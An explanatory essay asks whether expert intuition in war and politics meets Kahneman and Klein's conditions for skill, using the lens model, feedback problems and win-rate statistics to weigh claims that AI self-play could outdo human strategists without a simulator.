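# When expert intuition can be trusted, and whether war and politics meet the conditions

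## The question: did humans become good strategists without a simulator?

Expert intuition is a judgement that an experienced person makes immediately, before deliberately weighing alternatives, as when a nurse sees that an infant is ill or a chess master sees the right move. Not all of these judgements deserve trust. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who started with opposing views on the subject, agreed that experts develop skilled intuition only where the environment is regular and they get enough practice with clear feedback. It is hard to say whether war and politics meet those conditions, because wars are few, each differs from the last, and the results of a policy may take years to show.

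The answer matters to a dispute about artificial intelligence. Programs that learned by playing against themselves now play chess and Go far better than human champions, and some people expect AI to outdo humans in the same way at war and politics. Sceptics answer that games come with a perfect simulator and that war and politics have none. Such a simulator is a model of the task in which a learner can practise many times and see results that hold in the real task. Others reply that human strategists never had a simulator either. They assume that human strategists are good at what they do.

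### Learning by self-play

AlphaZero, a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind, is the usual example. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learns. The program starts with a neural network whose parameters are random, so its first games are close to random play. For any board position, the network gives a probability for each move and an estimate of how the game will end. Before every training move, the program uses these numbers to look ahead along 800 lines of play, and it tends to choose the move that the search visited most. When the game ends, the rules determine the score, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The program then adjusts the network to bring its estimates closer to the actual score and its move probabilities closer to how often the search visited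 each move. The updated network plays both sides of the next games. AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none.

AlphaZero studied no human games, but its designers gave it perfect knowledge of the rules, and its whole method depends on that knowledge. From the rules, the program can work out which position follows from a move, whether the game is over and who has won. Its practice games are therefore real games of chess, and what it learns from them applies to every other game of chess, but not much beyond chess. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning, notes that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

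### The simulator objection

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, states the objection in *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, published in Understanding AI. He was answering a reader, Isaac King, who had argued that the world, like chess, runs on fixed rules, the laws of physics, so a program could practise in a simulated world much as AlphaZero practised at chess.

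Lee grants part of this. OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to solve a Rubik's Cube, and the hand could then solve a real one, with some caveats. The simulation had flaws, but it only had to be good enough for the skill to carry over. Simulation is harder when a task involves other people. By 2021 the robotaxi company Waymo reported 20 million miles of driving on real roads and 20 billion in simulation, but its simulator still had to simplify how people behave. Lee points out that accurately simulating a police officer directing traffic would require simulating the officer's brain. Waymo could at least find errors in its simulator by comparing simulated traffic with what its cars had recorded on real streets.

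Lee then asks what would happen if Xi Jinping wanted an AI to find the best strategy for invading Taiwan. China could build a digital model of the Taiwan Strait and let the AI fight there. One obstacle is computing power, since the model would have to cover millions of soldiers and civilians in several countries. Faster computers might help with that, but China would still not know how many troops Taiwan has and where they are, whether Taiwan or its allies have secret weapons, how high morale is on either side, or whether the American public would favour intervention. An AI cannot deduce these things from first principles. China also cannot stage "practice invasions" to collect data for correcting the model, as Waymo did for its simulator with data from real driving.

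So a program that wins a simulated war has solved a different and probably easier problem than winning a real one, whereas computer chess is the real game. Lee does not call war games useless, and he expects that AI might improve them a good deal. But he disputes the stronger claim that self-play in a simulated world can push a system far beyond human performance.

Armed forces do have simulators, some built over decades with classified data on real weapons. Breaking Defense, a trade publication, described an attempt to use them to train software in SCEPTER, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for long-shot research. Marco Pravia of BAE Systems, one of three contractors, said these simulators need far too much computing power to be run millions of times, as chess can be. BAE therefore planned to train a simplified copy of the simulator and let the software practise on that. Human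 experts would have to judge which details the copy could safely leave out. Aaron Kofford, the programme's manager, said DARPA would tell whether any of it worked by having military planners look at the output and say whether it was useful.

That is a reasonable way to run an early research project. But it uses human planners' opinions as the measure of success, whereas chess has the result of the game, so the test is only as good as the planners' judgment.

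### The reply from human strategists

People have planned campaigns, won elections and negotiated treaties for thousands of years without first practicing over and over in an accurate simulation of the world. They read history, served under others, argued with colleagues and thought about what the enemy might do. If they became good at war and politics that way, a perfect simulator isn't necessary, and an AI system might manage without one too.

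King had made a related argument in a comment on an earlier piece in Understanding AI. He wrote that military planners look ahead much as chess players do. Hidden information changes only the method, he argued, because planners can assign probabilities to the opponent's possible moves and pick the action with the highest expected value. He concluded that geopolitics is the same kind of thing as a board game, only more complicated. Another reader objected that nobody knows the rules of real life. This reader wrote that nobody had expected Russia to get so bogged down in Ukraine, and that people have to find out by trying how well one weapon works against another. The objection is a good one, because an expected value is only as reliable as the probabilities that go into it. In war those probabilities come from the planner's own judgement, whereas AlphaZero could correct its estimates against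 millions of finished games.

In a later comment at Understanding AI, King conceded that even a superintelligence would need outside data to inform its simulations, but he still expected it to get more out of them than human engineers do. His remaining disagreement with Lee was about how much more.

The reply from human strategists rests on two premises, neither of which depends on King's comparison with board games: that some humans are good at war and politics, and that they became so without a perfect simulator. The second is safe, but there are serious reasons to doubt the first, even though everyone can name a great general or a gifted politician. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades scoring experts' political forecasts, found them much less accurate than the experts' confidence implied. Watts (2008), a retired Air Force officer who had headed the Pentagon's office of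 program analysis, judged in *US Combat Training, Operational Art, and Strategic Competence* that American strategic performance had, with a few exceptions, been deteriorating since the late 1960s or early 1970s. He thought that American strategists were prone to mistake a desirable goal for a strategy that could reach it against an enemy's resistance, and his main example was Iraq after 2003. This is one analyst's reading of one country's record, without any score to back it, and a decline implies that American strategy had once been better.

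If the doubt is justified, the human example would support Lee's argument rather than count against it. Strategists who are still poor at their work, after centuries of effort and with every incentive to improve, are what we would expect if Lee is right about learners who have no simulator.

A third possibility is that nobody could be much better at strategy. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that events involving many people over long periods are chaotic, so beyond some horizon even a very able forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. They add that nobody can confidently assess a country or company leader's long-term strategy until someone has carried it out. In their view, extra intelligence brings diminishing returns in strategy for people and machines alike, and the lack of a simulator is secondary.

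### What "good at war" might mean

Military writers divide war into three levels. Tactics is fighting an engagement, operations is designing a campaign, and strategy is linking military means to political ends. Watts illustrates them with Operation Desert Storm, the American-led campaign of January and February 1991 against the Iraqi forces that had occupied Kuwait. At the strategic level, the aims were to force Iraq out of Kuwait, restore Kuwait's government and promote security in the Persian Gulf. At the operational level, the campaign to achieve those aims was designed to win control of the air, attack Iraq's leadership and its means of command, destroy the Republican Guard and free Kuwait City. At the tactical level, an American armoured cavalry regiment fought the Guard's Tawakalna Division at a place called 73 Easting and, on a smaller scale, a single M1A1 tank destroyed six Iraqi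 T-72s.

A tank crew can be excellent in a badly designed campaign, and a well-designed campaign can serve a foolish policy. Anyone who claims that humans are good at war therefore has to specify the level. Watts suspects that the levels call for different kinds of thinking. He describes tactical problems as "tame", meaning that they are clearly stated, have solutions that can be recognised as right or wrong, and resemble other problems. He thinks operational and strategic problems are what the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called "wicked" in 1973. Each wicked problem is essentially unique, has no final test of success, and allows no trial and error because every attempt has lasting consequences. (Psychologists of learning use the word differently, for a setting whose feedback misleads.) On this account, the tactician can rely on trained pattern recognition, while the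 officer who designs a campaign has to reason. Watts does not rule out a role for intuition at the higher levels, and he offers the boundary as a supposition.

Much of the evidence about human strategists concerns forecasts, which observers can score once they know the outcome. A decision is a choice between actions, and it depends on the stakes as well as the odds. Someone who puts the chance of an attack at 20 percent may be right to prepare for it, even if no attack comes. Intuition is a way of reaching either a forecast or a decision, and people can also use calculation or a mixture of the two.

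An incident from Desert Storm, which Watts takes from Klein's work, shows the difference between an intuition and a decision. In February 1991 Lieutenant Commander Michael Riley, the anti-air warfare officer on the British destroyer HMS *Gloucester*, saw a radar contact approaching his ship. It could have been an Iraqi Silkworm missile large enough to sink the ship, or an American A-6 aircraft returning from an attack. Riley later said that he knew within five seconds that it was a missile. That judgement was intuitive, but deciding whether to fire would have required him to weigh the consequences of each possible error even if he had been unsure. The ship's officers could not confirm that he was right until four hours later. Riley believed that he had noticed the contact accelerating, but the radar tape showed that he could not have detected any acceleration so early. An analyst later identified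 the likely cue, which was that the contact had first appeared farther from the coast than a higher-flying A-6 would have. It had also come from the direction of a known missile site. Riley's judgement was correct but his explanation was wrong, so an expert's explanation is weak evidence about where a skill comes from. Confidence is also weak evidence that a judgement is correct. Watts compares this case with that of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake in 1988.

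"Good" also needs defining. Strategic competence, the ability to choose actions that advance one's aims against opponents who are choosing too, can be measured absolutely or relatively. Chess allows both. For positions with six pieces or fewer, and some with seven, exhaustive calculation has produced tables of the best possible move, and anyone can check a player against them. For the rest of the game, Elo ratings compare players by their results against one another. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* uses the difference between the two measures to make a point about AI. Stockfish is rated about 3700 against a human record of 2882, which gives it theoretical odds of about 100 to 1 against the best human player at his peak. It has this advantage even though it plays imperfectly and does not understand every position better than every human does.

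No one can look up the best move in a war, so people mostly praise generals for whom they beat. This is a rough measure of skill relative to their opponents. One side usually comes out ahead even when both have blundered, and it may have done so because it had more troops or money. Chess players can play each other under the same rules until their ratings settle, but two states seldom fight often enough, or under similar enough conditions, for anyone to rate their commanders this way.

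## Valid cues: the first condition for skilled intuition

Even when nobody can rate commanders by their results, we can ask whether their work is the kind at which people become skilled. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein recommend asking this about every kind of expert.

The two men reached this position from opposite directions. Klein had spent much of his career in naturalistic decision making, which studies experienced people at work. The field grew out of research on chess by Adriaan de Groot, who found that grandmasters quickly saw the most promising moves, while mediocre players often never considered the best ones. William Chase and Herbert Simon later estimated that a chess master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns at sight. Researchers in Klein's field found similar abilities outside games. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter studied nurses in a neonatal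 intensive care unit who could tell that infants were developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how they knew, so the researchers questioned them about particular cases and worked out which signs they were using. Some of these signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

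Kahneman's field, heuristics and biases, started from the failures of experts. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared how well human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as academic success and violence. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but they were more accurate in almost every case. Kahneman read Meehl's book in 1955, while assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. After field tests and an interview, he felt sure he knew how a candidate would do in training and eventually in combat. Figures from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. He still felt just as sure about each new candidate, an experience he called the illusion of validity.

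These findings are compatible, because they concern different experts. Shanteau (1992) pointed out in *Competence in experts* that decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive psychologists had mostly studied experts in static subjects such as physics. The two groups of researchers also used different standards. Klein's colleagues usually counted people as experts if their peers ranked them among the best in the profession. Kahneman's colleagues compared experts with the best prediction a formula could make from the same information, and an experienced clinician can predict more accurately than every novice but less accurately than the formula.

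### Recognition and the fire commanders

Kahneman and Klein both accept Simon's definition of skilled intuition. A cue in the situation reminds the expert of something stored in memory, and that memory contains the answer. Simon wrote that "intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." On this view, a nurse recognises a sick infant much as she notices that a friend looks tired.

Klein's research on fire commanders shows how recognition can lead to a decision. In work published in 1986, he and two colleagues studied how commanders made good decisions without time to list and compare options. The researchers expected each commander to weigh just two options, but the commanders usually thought of only one.

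This led to the recognition-primed decision model, in which a commander recognises what kind of fire he is facing and a plausible course of action comes to mind. He then imagines carrying it out in the building in front of him and looks for a point where it would go wrong. If he finds none, he acts. If he finds a problem, he tries to adjust the plan, and if he can't easily do that, he imagines the next most plausible option. He stops at the first plan that seems to work, without asking whether another might be better.

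Only the recognition is intuitive in this account. Imagining the plan is deliberate, and it gives the commander a chance to catch a bad first idea. But both steps depend on the same knowledge of how flames spread and buildings collapse, which the commanders had built up over more than a decade of fighting fires, imagining them and talking about them. A commander who has misread the fire will probably test the plan against the wrong fire too. This explains how experts can decide quickly and well, but a confident amateur could go through the same steps and choose badly. The expert chooses better because the patterns they have stored correspond to something stable in the world.

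### What makes an environment valid

Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must contain valid cues, and the person must have an adequate opportunity to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

Kahneman and Klein use "validity" to describe a property of the environment. An environment has high validity if there are stable relations between objectively identifiable cues and later events or the results of possible actions. A building that is about to collapse in a fire very probably shows early signs of it, whether or not any firefighter has learned to read them. Public information is unlikely to show which share will rise, because traders would already have acted on it and moved the price. Kahneman and Klein would therefore trust an experienced fire commander's judgment about a building more than a trader's judgment about a share.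 They consider validity fairly high in medicine and firefighting, and close to zero for predictions of individual share prices and long-term forecasts of political events.

Validity also depends on what the expert is trying to do. Larrick and Feiler (2015) point out in *Expertise in Decision Making* that financial analysts can estimate what a company is worth, because its earnings, its competitors and the growth of its market are all informative. But analysts cannot reliably predict how the share price will change, because the price already reflects those estimates. Similarly, professional American football teams are good at assessing college players, and the players they pick early do tend to have better careers. But because every team invests heavily in assessment, no team consistently picks better than the others.

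Someone who compared the teams only with one another would see results that look like luck and might wrongly conclude that none of them had any skill. The same mistake is possible with generals, because two commanders could both be far better than any amateur and still have results against each other that look random.

Valid cues do not guarantee that people will learn to use them. Kahneman and Klein cite baseball scouts, who had plenty of opportunity to learn to judge players but gave too much weight to appearance and too little to variables that mattered. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that talented people will eventually develop skill wherever the cues are valid and the feedback is good. The scouts' feedback may have been worse than it seemed, since a young player's career takes years to unfold. In settings that the psychologist Robin Hogarth calls "wicked," people even learn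 the wrong cues from misleading feedback.

Experts cannot tell by introspection whether an intuition is skilled, because an unskilled one comes to mind as easily and feels the same. Confidence depends largely on how well the pieces of information fit together, even if each piece is poor. If several weak reports contain the same story, people tend to become overconfident and then present their conclusion to others more forcefully than the evidence justifies.

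### Professions with and without real expertise

Shanteau reviewed the evidence on which professions develop expertise. Kahneman and Klein give his results as follows.

| Result | Professions |
|---|---|
| Expertise | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor performance despite experience | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
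| Expertise in some activities but not others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

Experts did better where outcomes were predictable and where they had plenty of experience and good feedback. Shanteau also thought it helped if the thing they were judging, such as a soil sample, stayed the same while they judged it. War changes during the judgment, but so does a fire, and Kahneman and Klein still rate firefighting fairly high in validity, so a changing situation does not rule out skill. The table includes no generals, diplomats or politicians. The closest profession is intelligence analysis, whose members are among the poor performers.

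But professionals can have real skill in some of their tasks and none in others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, and they believe that most professions are like this. Auditors who are expert with hard figures such as accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than they predict hail.

Kahneman suggests that fractionated expertise helps to explain why professionals become overconfident. An intelligence analyst may know a great deal about an international conflict and get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements, much of it encouraging. Feedback on long-term judgements is late, rare and ambiguous, so the analyst has little reason to notice that their skill doesn't extend to them. Johnston makes a similar distinction in *Reducing Analytic Error*, an article on intelligence analysis. He writes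 that experts recognise patterns and solve problems better than novices, but that their forecasts are unreliable, which he blames on specialisation itself.

Klein is more interested in experts who face a situation they have never seen while doing their usual task, such as firefighters in a skyscraper where the heat shielding on the steel is unexpectedly damaged. He thinks a real expert will often notice that something does not fit, which is a more hopeful view than Kahneman's. Both can be right, because noticing that a fire looks strange is a different ability from noticing that one's own hunch has no basis.

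### The lens model

Psychologists use an equation to separate what the judge contributes to accuracy from what the environment allows. The equation is part of the lens model, which Egon Brunswik developed in the mid-twentieth century. Ledyard Tucker put the equation into its standard form in 1964. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) explains it with a study of physicians who looked at biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and estimated how long each patient would live.

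The features of the slides are the cues. A researcher gives each feature a numerical value and then fits two linear formulas, each of which multiplies the cues by weights and adds them up. One formula predicts how long the patients actually lived. The other predicts what the physician said. The equation is:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

- r is achievement, the correlation between the physician's estimates and the actual survival times. It is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relation.
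- Re is environmental predictability, the correlation between actual survival and the first formula's predictions. It shows how much the cues reveal to someone who weights them as well as possible.
- Rs is consistency, the correlation between the physician's estimates and the second formula's predictions. It is high if the physician treats similar slides alike.
- G is matching, the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is high if the physician gives the cues the weights that they deserve.
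- C is the correlation between the errors of the two formulas. It is above zero if the physician knows something useful that the formulas miss, such as a feature that the researcher did not list or a combination of features that matters only together.

The square roots stand for how much of the outcomes and judgements the linear formulas leave unexplained. If C is zero, the second half of the equation disappears and achievement equals G × Re × Rs.

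For a judge with G = 0.8, Rs = 0.8 and C = 0, achievement (r) is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.58, in an environment where Re = 0.9, but only 0.19 where Re = 0.3. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in outcomes that the judgements account for. Here that share falls from about 33 percent to about 4 percent, although the judge weights the cues just as well and is just as consistent. Poor predictions alone therefore do not show whether the expert or the environment is at fault. When C is zero, r cannot exceed Re, however able the judge, so Larrick and Feiler treat Re as a limit on expertise. Their extreme case is a fair coin, where Re is zero and there is nothing to learn.

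Re can underestimate validity because it measures only the linear effects of the cues the researcher included. If a researcher had studied the neonatal nurses using a list of cues from the medical literature, Re would have been too low, because the list would have lacked some of the signs the nurses used.

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined 78 papers that covered 259 tasks and almost 320,000 individual judgements. (The 2008 journal version covers 249 tasks.) On average, achievement was 0.55, matching 0.81, predictability 0.79, consistency 0.80 and C only 0.05. The judge in the example is therefore quite ordinary, and the environment with Re = 0.9 is somewhat more predictable than most that psychologists have studied.

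These averages provide little direct evidence about war or politics. Researchers ran 208 of the tasks in laboratories, often with two or three cues and answers they already knew, and only 27 tasks used experts. In those 27, matching was lower than among novices (0.68 against 0.83), but C was much higher (0.17 against 0.03). The experts were apparently using information the researchers had left out of their formulas. After Karelaia and Hogarth adjusted for differences in predictability and C, experts matched the environment as well as novices did, but were more consistent.

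### Why algorithms gain from consistency

In 1970 Lewis Goldberg showed how much inconsistency reduces accuracy. He asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements. He then compared the clinicians with their formulas on a new set of cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate. Because each formula was based only on one clinician's judgements, its advantage had to come from applying that clinician's own rule consistently.

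In the lens model, replacing a judge with such a formula means setting Rs to 1. For the judge in the example, this raises achievement from 0.58 to 0.72 in the predictable environment and from 0.19 to 0.24 in the unpredictable one. An algorithm fitted to actual outcomes can do even better, because its weights can also be better than the judge's.

| | Re = 0.9 | Re = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| The judge (G = 0.8, Rs = 0.8) | 0.58 | 0.19 |
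| A formula that imitates the judge (G = 0.8, Rs = 1) | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| A formula with the best weights (G = 1, Rs = 1) | 0.90 | 0.30 |

Kahneman and Klein claim that people do markedly worse than algorithms in low-validity environments because statistical analysis is better at finding weak cues and algorithms use those cues consistently. They cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared human judgement with mechanical prediction. The algorithms did better in 63 studies and the clinicians in 8, with no difference in the other 65. These tasks were generally noisy or very complex, and the algorithms also made many errors, though fewer than the clinicians. No study showed clinicians overlooking a strong cue that the algorithm had found. Kahneman and Klein think such an oversight is unlikely, because people usually find simple, valid cues if they get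 enough experience and rapid feedback.

The worked example supports the point about consistency, but it does not explain why low validity should make the difference. Perfect consistency improves achievement by a quarter in both environments, and the absolute gain is larger in the predictable one. Karelaia and Hogarth also found that, for judges of equal consistency, a formula that imitates them had a greater advantage in more predictable environments.

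The argument also requires that people be less consistent where cues are weak, and there is some evidence that they are. Predictability and consistency had a correlation of 0.52 in field studies, but none in laboratory studies. If the judge's consistency fell to 0.5 in the environment with Re = 0.3, achievement would be only 0.12, and a perfectly consistent formula would double it. These data give less support to the other reason, that people have trouble finding weak cues, because matching was no worse in unpredictable environments than in predictable ones. Formulas that imitated novices beat the novices by 0.11 on average, but formulas that imitated experts beat the experts by only about 0.01, because they lost the experts' extra knowledge.

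Kahneman and Klein also list requirements for algorithms: an adequate set of variables, an outcome that can be measured reliably, a body of similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and conditions that are unlikely to change soon. Bank loans meet these requirements, and algorithms have largely replaced loan officers. Wars and diplomatic crises mostly fail to meet them because they are few and dissimilar, and people may argue for decades about how one turned out. Low validity is therefore a reason to distrust a strategist's intuition, but it does not mean that anyone can build a formula to replace it.

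### Poker, warfare and long-term politics

Kahneman and Klein write that some environments are both highly valid and substantially uncertain, and that "Poker and warfare are examples." The best moves in such environments reliably improve the chance of success without guaranteeing it, so the uncertainty of war does not imply that its validity is low.

In poker, for example, suppose that a player learns to tell hands that win 55 percent of the time from hands that win 45 percent of the time. If both kinds are equally common, the correlation between the cue and the result of a single hand is only 0.1, so anyone using it to predict winners would do little better than chance. But over 1,000 hands of each kind, the player can expect to win 550 of the better hands and 450 of the others, so the cue is a very good guide to which bet is better. This is why the definition of validity includes stable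 relations between cues and the results of possible actions, as well as between cues and events.

In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use the term "objective ignorance" for the unknowns that limit how accurate any prediction can be. It includes what nobody could know in advance, such as the next card from a shuffled deck, and what someone could know but the person predicting does not, such as the cards in an opponent's hand. A poker player has a great deal of objective ignorance about each hand, and skill can't remove it. But the cues the player can see may still be valid, because they may have a stable relation to which bets pay off. Similarly, a general who doesn't know where the enemy's reserves are can't be sure of winning, but he may still know which deployment gives him the better chance.

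The comparison is coherent, but that doesn't show it is true of war. Kahneman and Klein argue in the body of their article that poker and bridge offer valid cues. They put warfare alongside poker only in their list of conclusions, without a study, an example or an argument. Their closest thing to evidence is a remark that researchers have found the recognition-primed decision model in military command and control as well as in firefighting. That finding is about how commanders decide and doesn't show how often they are right. Poker also has a fixed deck and fixed rules, so a player can calculate many of the odds, whereas in war new weapons and new opponents may change which moves are best.

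Philip Tetlock found that experts were no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. Because the experts failed so consistently, Kahneman and Klein conclude that the cause is the environment. They argue that large historical developments are too complex to forecast, and that the task is "simply impossible". In their thought experiment, if the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, the twentieth century would surely have been very different, but nobody could say how.

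The thought experiment shows that small accidents can have enormous consequences, but not that every long-term political question depends on them. The low achievement of Tetlock's experts does not prove that Re is low, either. In the lens model, achievement can also be low because judges weight the cues badly or use them inconsistently, and experts who seldom get clear feedback might well do both. A better test would be whether any person or formula could do better on the same questions.

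The claim about warfare and the claim about political forecasts can both be true, because they concern different tasks. A company commander deciding where to place his machine guns is choosing an action whose effects he will soon see, and terrain and fields of fire may matter in much the same way from one engagement to the next. Someone who forecasts the government of a foreign country ten years ahead has to allow for many decisions that nobody has made yet. But warfare also includes the decision to invade, and a leader who wants to replace a foreign government has to predict how that country's politics will develop after the fighting. Kahneman and Klein think nobody can make that sort of forecast. Their claim about warfare is therefore most plausible for tactics and least plausible for strategy, though they don't make this distinction.

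In a joint interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman and Klein discussed strategic business decisions, such as entering a market or buying another company. Like strategic decisions in war, these are large and infrequent, and rivals can react to them. Klein said that none of them takes place in a high-validity environment, but that there is enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions, as long as they test them deliberately. Kahneman was warier, saying that he trusts intuition less when problems are unique or nearly so, and that executives may leave out whole aspects of a problem, such as what their competitors might do.

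Klein also described a lieutenant general he had met in Iraq, who spent his first year there discovering that his assumptions were wrong and came to a completely different view of how to do things. Klein told the story to praise the general's open mind. Although it is only one case, it also suggests that a senior officer's long experience may not supply the right intuitions for a new kind of war.

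## Practice and feedback: the second condition

A regular environment only helps people who have had the chance to learn its regularities, which takes many cases and feedback on how each judgement or decision turned out. Weather forecasters have both. Larrick and Feiler describe how a forecaster predicts whether it will rain in the next 24 hours, finds out a day later, and repeats this for years. A study published in 1977 found that when forecasters gave a 90 percent chance of rain, it rained 90 percent of the time.

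Experience is not the same as practice. Larrick and Feiler note that people stop improving if they keep repeating easy cases, so thousands of hours of tennis against beginners will not produce a champion. An officer's years of service are likewise a poor measure of practice at war, because most officers spend most of those years at peace.

Even many cases with immediate results may not be enough. In *Expertise*, Collins describes an experiment by Ball and colleagues (1991) in which 72 MBA students tried to buy a company 20 times in a row and saw the result of each offer. In the standard version of this problem, the company is worth between $0 and $100 to its owner, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to the buyer. Only the owner knows the value, and he rejects any offer below it. If he accepts an offer of $60, the company is worth between $0 and $60 to him, or $30 on average. It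 is then worth an average of $45 to the student, who loses $15. Every offer above zero loses money on average for the same reason, so the best offer is zero. Only 5 of the 72 students learned this. Luck probably misled some of the others, since about a third of accepted offers make a profit.

### Four ways feedback fails

Feedback in war and politics is usually much worse than it was for those students, partly because it may be rare. China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, so the officers commanding an invasion of Taiwan would have no experience of commanding in a major war.

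Feedback may also come too late to teach the people who made the decision. In 1953 the American and British intelligence services helped overthrow Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, and strengthen the Shah. For 25 years the operation could seem like a success. Then the revolution of 1979 brought in a government hostile to the United States and Britain. By then President Eisenhower, who had approved the coup, and Allen Dulles, who had run the CIA, had been dead for ten years.

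Ambiguous feedback leaves people unsure what caused the result. The United States sent about 30,000 extra troops to Iraq in 2007, and violence then fell sharply. But many Sunni tribes had turned against al-Qaeda, and militias had already driven many people out of Baghdad's mixed neighbourhoods. An officer who served there could not tell from the result alone how much the extra troops had contributed, or whether to recommend the same policy in another war.

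Finally, feedback can be misleading. American commanders in Vietnam measured progress by the number of enemy dead. Their units had an incentive to report high numbers, and some counted dead civilians as enemy soldiers, so headquarters could see steady progress even though the United States was not winning the war.

Misleading feedback does the most harm to intuition because it makes people more confident in their mistakes. People who get little feedback may at least realise they have not been tested.

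### Wicked and kind environments

Hogarth calls an environment wicked when its feedback is misleading. (Larrick and Feiler also apply the word to late and ambiguous feedback.) Kahneman and Klein repeat one of Hogarth's examples, which he took from the physician and essayist Lewis Thomas. A doctor in the early twentieth century often sensed that a patient on his ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues, without washing his hands in between. The patients he suspected did develop typhoid, because he was infecting them.

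This doctor had plenty of cases and clear results, but another year on the ward would only have made him more confident in his ability. He could have found his mistake only by comparing these patients with similar patients he had not touched. A government can make the same mistake when it suspects that a neighbour is preparing for war. It mobilises its army, the neighbour mobilises in response, and the government takes this as proof that it was right.

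In a later paper (2015), Hogarth, Tomás Lejarraga and Emre Soyer developed a more general account. They distinguish the setting in which people acquire information from the setting in which they use it. A learning environment is kind if the two settings match closely, and wicked if they do not. Brooker (2019) applies this account to engineering in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*.

On this definition, people can learn true lessons and still have the wrong intuitions later if conditions change. Chess players do not have this problem, because the rules stay the same. By 1918 French commanders had learned from years of bloody attacks to advance slowly, under tight control and behind heavy artillery fire. This worked against the German army of 1918, but in May 1940 German armoured divisions moved faster than French headquarters could respond.

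### How many contests it takes to recognise skill

Suppose an average commander wins 50 percent of evenly matched contests and a good one wins 60 percent. An observer who sees only who won wants to set a pass mark for the share of wins that an average commander would reach by luck only 5 percent of the time and a good one 80 percent of the time. Both thresholds are conventional in statistics. The number of contests required, n, follows in four steps.

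1. An average commander's share of wins varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. (The standard deviation measures how far results typically stray from their average.)
2. For him to pass only 5 percent of the time, the pass mark must be 1.645 standard deviations above 0.5, which is 0.5 + 0.823/√n.
3. A good commander's share varies around 0.6 with a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4)/√n, or 0.49/√n. For him to pass 80 percent of the time, the pass mark must be 0.842 standard deviations below 0.6, which is 0.6 − 0.412/√n.
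4. Both expressions describe the same pass mark, so 0.1 = 1.235/√n. This makes √n equal to 12.35 and n about 153.

The observer therefore needs about 150 contests, and the pass mark is a win rate of about 57 percent. If the good commander wins 75 percent of the time, the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.25 and the observer needs about 23 contests. Napoleon fought about 60 battles, far more than most generals, and many of those battles were not evenly matched.

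A commander who wants to improve has a harder problem than the observer. Suppose one method of attack wins 60 percent of the time and another 50 percent, and the commander knows neither figure. By the same standards, he would have to try each method about 300 times to find out from results alone which was better.

People can learn faster from a failed attack if they see why it failed. A company commander who watches a hidden machine gun stop his men does not need 300 attacks to learn to look for machine guns. But this works only if he has identified the real cause, and in a large campaign people often disagree about the cause.

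### Fermi and the great generals

In *Is the Result Due to Mathematical Probability or Individual Merit?*, Hunter quotes a well-known story that makes a similar point about luck. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, how many generals were great. Groves said about three in a hundred, defining a great general as one who had won five major battles in a row. Fermi replied that if the two sides are roughly equal, a general has an even chance of winning each battle and a 1 in 32 chance of winning five in a row, which is about three in a hundred. He concluded that the winning streaks were due to probability, not genius.

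The conversation may never have taken place. A contributor to *"Great generals" and mathematics*, a discussion on the Straight Dope message board, reported that the story does not appear in Laura Fermi's memoir of her husband or in a recent biography of Groves. Another found that the astronomer Carl Sagan had told a version without Groves. Sagan said he had heard it at the University of Chicago.

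The arithmetic attributed to Fermi is correct, but it does not support his conclusion. Suppose that half of all generals win 60 percent of their battles and the other half win 40 percent. About 4.4 percent would then win five in a row, and a general's rough guess is too imprecise to distinguish that from the 3.1 percent expected by chance. Yet 88 percent of the generals with five straight wins would come from the better half. The story shows that luck alone could produce a few impressive records, so there is good reason not to treat a winning streak as proof of skill, but it does not show that generals are equally good.

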